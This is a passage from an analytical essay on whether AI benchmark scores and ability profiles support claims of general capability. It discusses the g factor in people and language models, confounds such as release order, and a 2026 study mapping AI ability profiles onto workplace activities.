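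This is the clearest reason to reject the fourth premise. The median doesn't reflect how well the AI does on the worst step, but the project depends on that step. The AI might be very valuable if a company gave that step to a person, but the company would then be using it as an assistant rather than as a replacement for a generally capable worker.

Dividing the work like this requires knowing which step is weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses the case in which a user can't tell. It points out that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively, because it may answer one request correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly with equal confidence. It cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved performance on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked much the same.

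### Why a short test reveals so much about a person

Employers, universities and armies still routinely draw conclusions about people from short tests, with some success. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises later research, in which a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between people across a set of tests. The correlations between tests are well established, but psychologists still disagree about whether this factor is a real mental capacity or only a summary of those correlations.

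They make a good result on a few tests informative about the rest. In the earlier example of ten abilities with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. By the same reasoning, one in 12 would be above the median on all of eleven. Of the people who are above the median on the first ten, the share who are also above it on the eleventh is therefore

$$\frac{1/12}{1/11} = \frac{11}{12} \approx 92\%.$$

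If abilities were independent, it would be 50%. We could test ten abilities and be fairly confident about an eleventh without testing it.

People also share many abilities that tests don't measure. Prunty and colleagues point out that employers can focus on how applicants differ because adult applicants normally have the same basic perception, reasoning and communication. For example, employers don't test whether applicants for an accounting job understand that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

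### Do abilities go together in AI systems?

AI systems' scores on different tests appear to be even more closely related than people's. Krakauer compared 19 language models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Haznitrama and colleagues found 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor stronger than the one usually found in people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation between tests of 0.73 in that study and 0.56 in another.

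These figures are probably too high, for reasons that don't apply to people. Krakauer stresses that models are released in order, each designed to improve on the last, so later models are better than early ones at everything. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged five to fifteen because both increase with age. If progress over time contributes nine times as much to the variation in each of two scores as everything else does, the scores will have a correlation of 0.9 even if they are uncorrelated among models released on the same day.

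The tests are also alike, which Ilić and Gignac thought had probably inflated their result. They declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence because their tests didn't cover spatial ability. Some of the correlation may arise because models train on overlapping text from the internet and developers work towards the same well-known benchmarks.

Krakauer tried to reduce the effect of release order by looking at shorter periods. On four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when models trained to reason at length had become common. He interprets the drop as a sign that AI systems are becoming more specialised, but acknowledges that the data are too limited to support much. With only four models, the first factor must account for at least a third of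 the variation even if the tests have nothing in common, and chance will usually raise it well above that. Showing whether the factor is weakening would require a much larger sample of models from a single year.

Even a perfect correlation between task scores across AI systems wouldn't make the inference valid. If every model scored exactly 40 points lower on reading clocks than on algebra, the correlation would be 1. But a whole generation of models could still be above the median person at algebra and below the median person at reading clocks, because the correlation depends only on how the models compare with each other. The inference works for people because the person who takes the test and the people who set the median come from the same population. An AI doesn't belong to that population, so the 92% doesn't apply to it.

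Haznitrama and colleagues observed this in practice. In the same study that produced their strong general factor, models that did well on text did badly at finding tokens in pictures, a game that people manage easily. *AwarenessBench* (2026) found a similar pattern across 13 cognitive functions. The best model did better than all three groups of people on nine of them, but the models as a whole lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. The models' scores had an average range of 45.27 points, compared with 9.44 for the three groups. That contrast exaggerates the difference between people and models, because averaging over a group hides how much its members differ.

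The argument from sampled tasks to general capability therefore needs a fifth premise, that the AI's untested abilities compare with people's about as well as its tested ones do. A proper random sample can support a claim about the population it came from without this premise. The argument needs it when someone extends the claim to work that the sampling frame left out, or to one particular task. A century of testing supports a similar premise about people, but the clock-face and hidden-token examples are evidence against it for AI.

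### Can a profile of abilities predict performance at work?

If one overall score can't show general capability, a profile of separate abilities might be better evidence. In an August 2026 report, Prunty and colleagues compare such a profile to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which predicts whether she will clear a given bar. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her past attempts predicts very little unless we also know how high those bars were. They argue that predictability can matter more than raw ability. A company can work around a system that always fails at the same kind of task, but if the failures are unpredictable, someone has to check everything.

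They estimated the abilities of six AI systems from Google and OpenAI using about 19,500 questions from existing tests, with each question rated for its mental demands. Then they asked 410 employees which activities mattered most in their jobs and which abilities each activity required. They used both sets of results to score each system's suitability for 18 kinds of work, such as research, checking and building rapport with customers. The score uses a weighted geometric mean of the abilities, so a serious weakness lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

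All six systems had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects that are out of view. The better systems were ahead mainly in planning and in combining information, and only slightly ahead in knowledge. The similarity fits the idea that current AI systems are generally uneven, not just one model, although six systems from two companies are a small sample. The low points are also less certain than they look, because the same level isn't meant to be equivalent across abilities.

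The suitability scores distinguished systems much better than they distinguished activities. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems barely changed between activities. Employees gave high weights to the same few abilities, such as planning, memory and language, for almost every activity. A manager could use the scores to choose between systems and to pick likely candidates for a trial. Research, administration and data analysis ranked as the best places to start when Prunty and colleagues also accounted for how important each activity was to people's jobs.

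The manager can't tell from the scores whether a system will do the work. The employees rated how much each ability *matters* for an activity, not how much of it the activity demands, so the scores aren't probabilities of success. We can know that an athlete's job involves a lot of jumping without knowing how high the athlete must jump. Prunty and colleagues checked their method on 20 simulated systems and recovered the true profiles well, but the simulation made the same assumptions as the analysis. They haven't compared the scores with AI performance in real workplaces.

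AI may also succeed at a task without using the abilities a person would use. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely on planning and AI may rely more on matching patterns. They also tested the models mostly on text and without tools, so the models' profiles don't reflect what they could do with other software. For example, a program that records where objects are could largely make up for a model's trouble keeping track of them.
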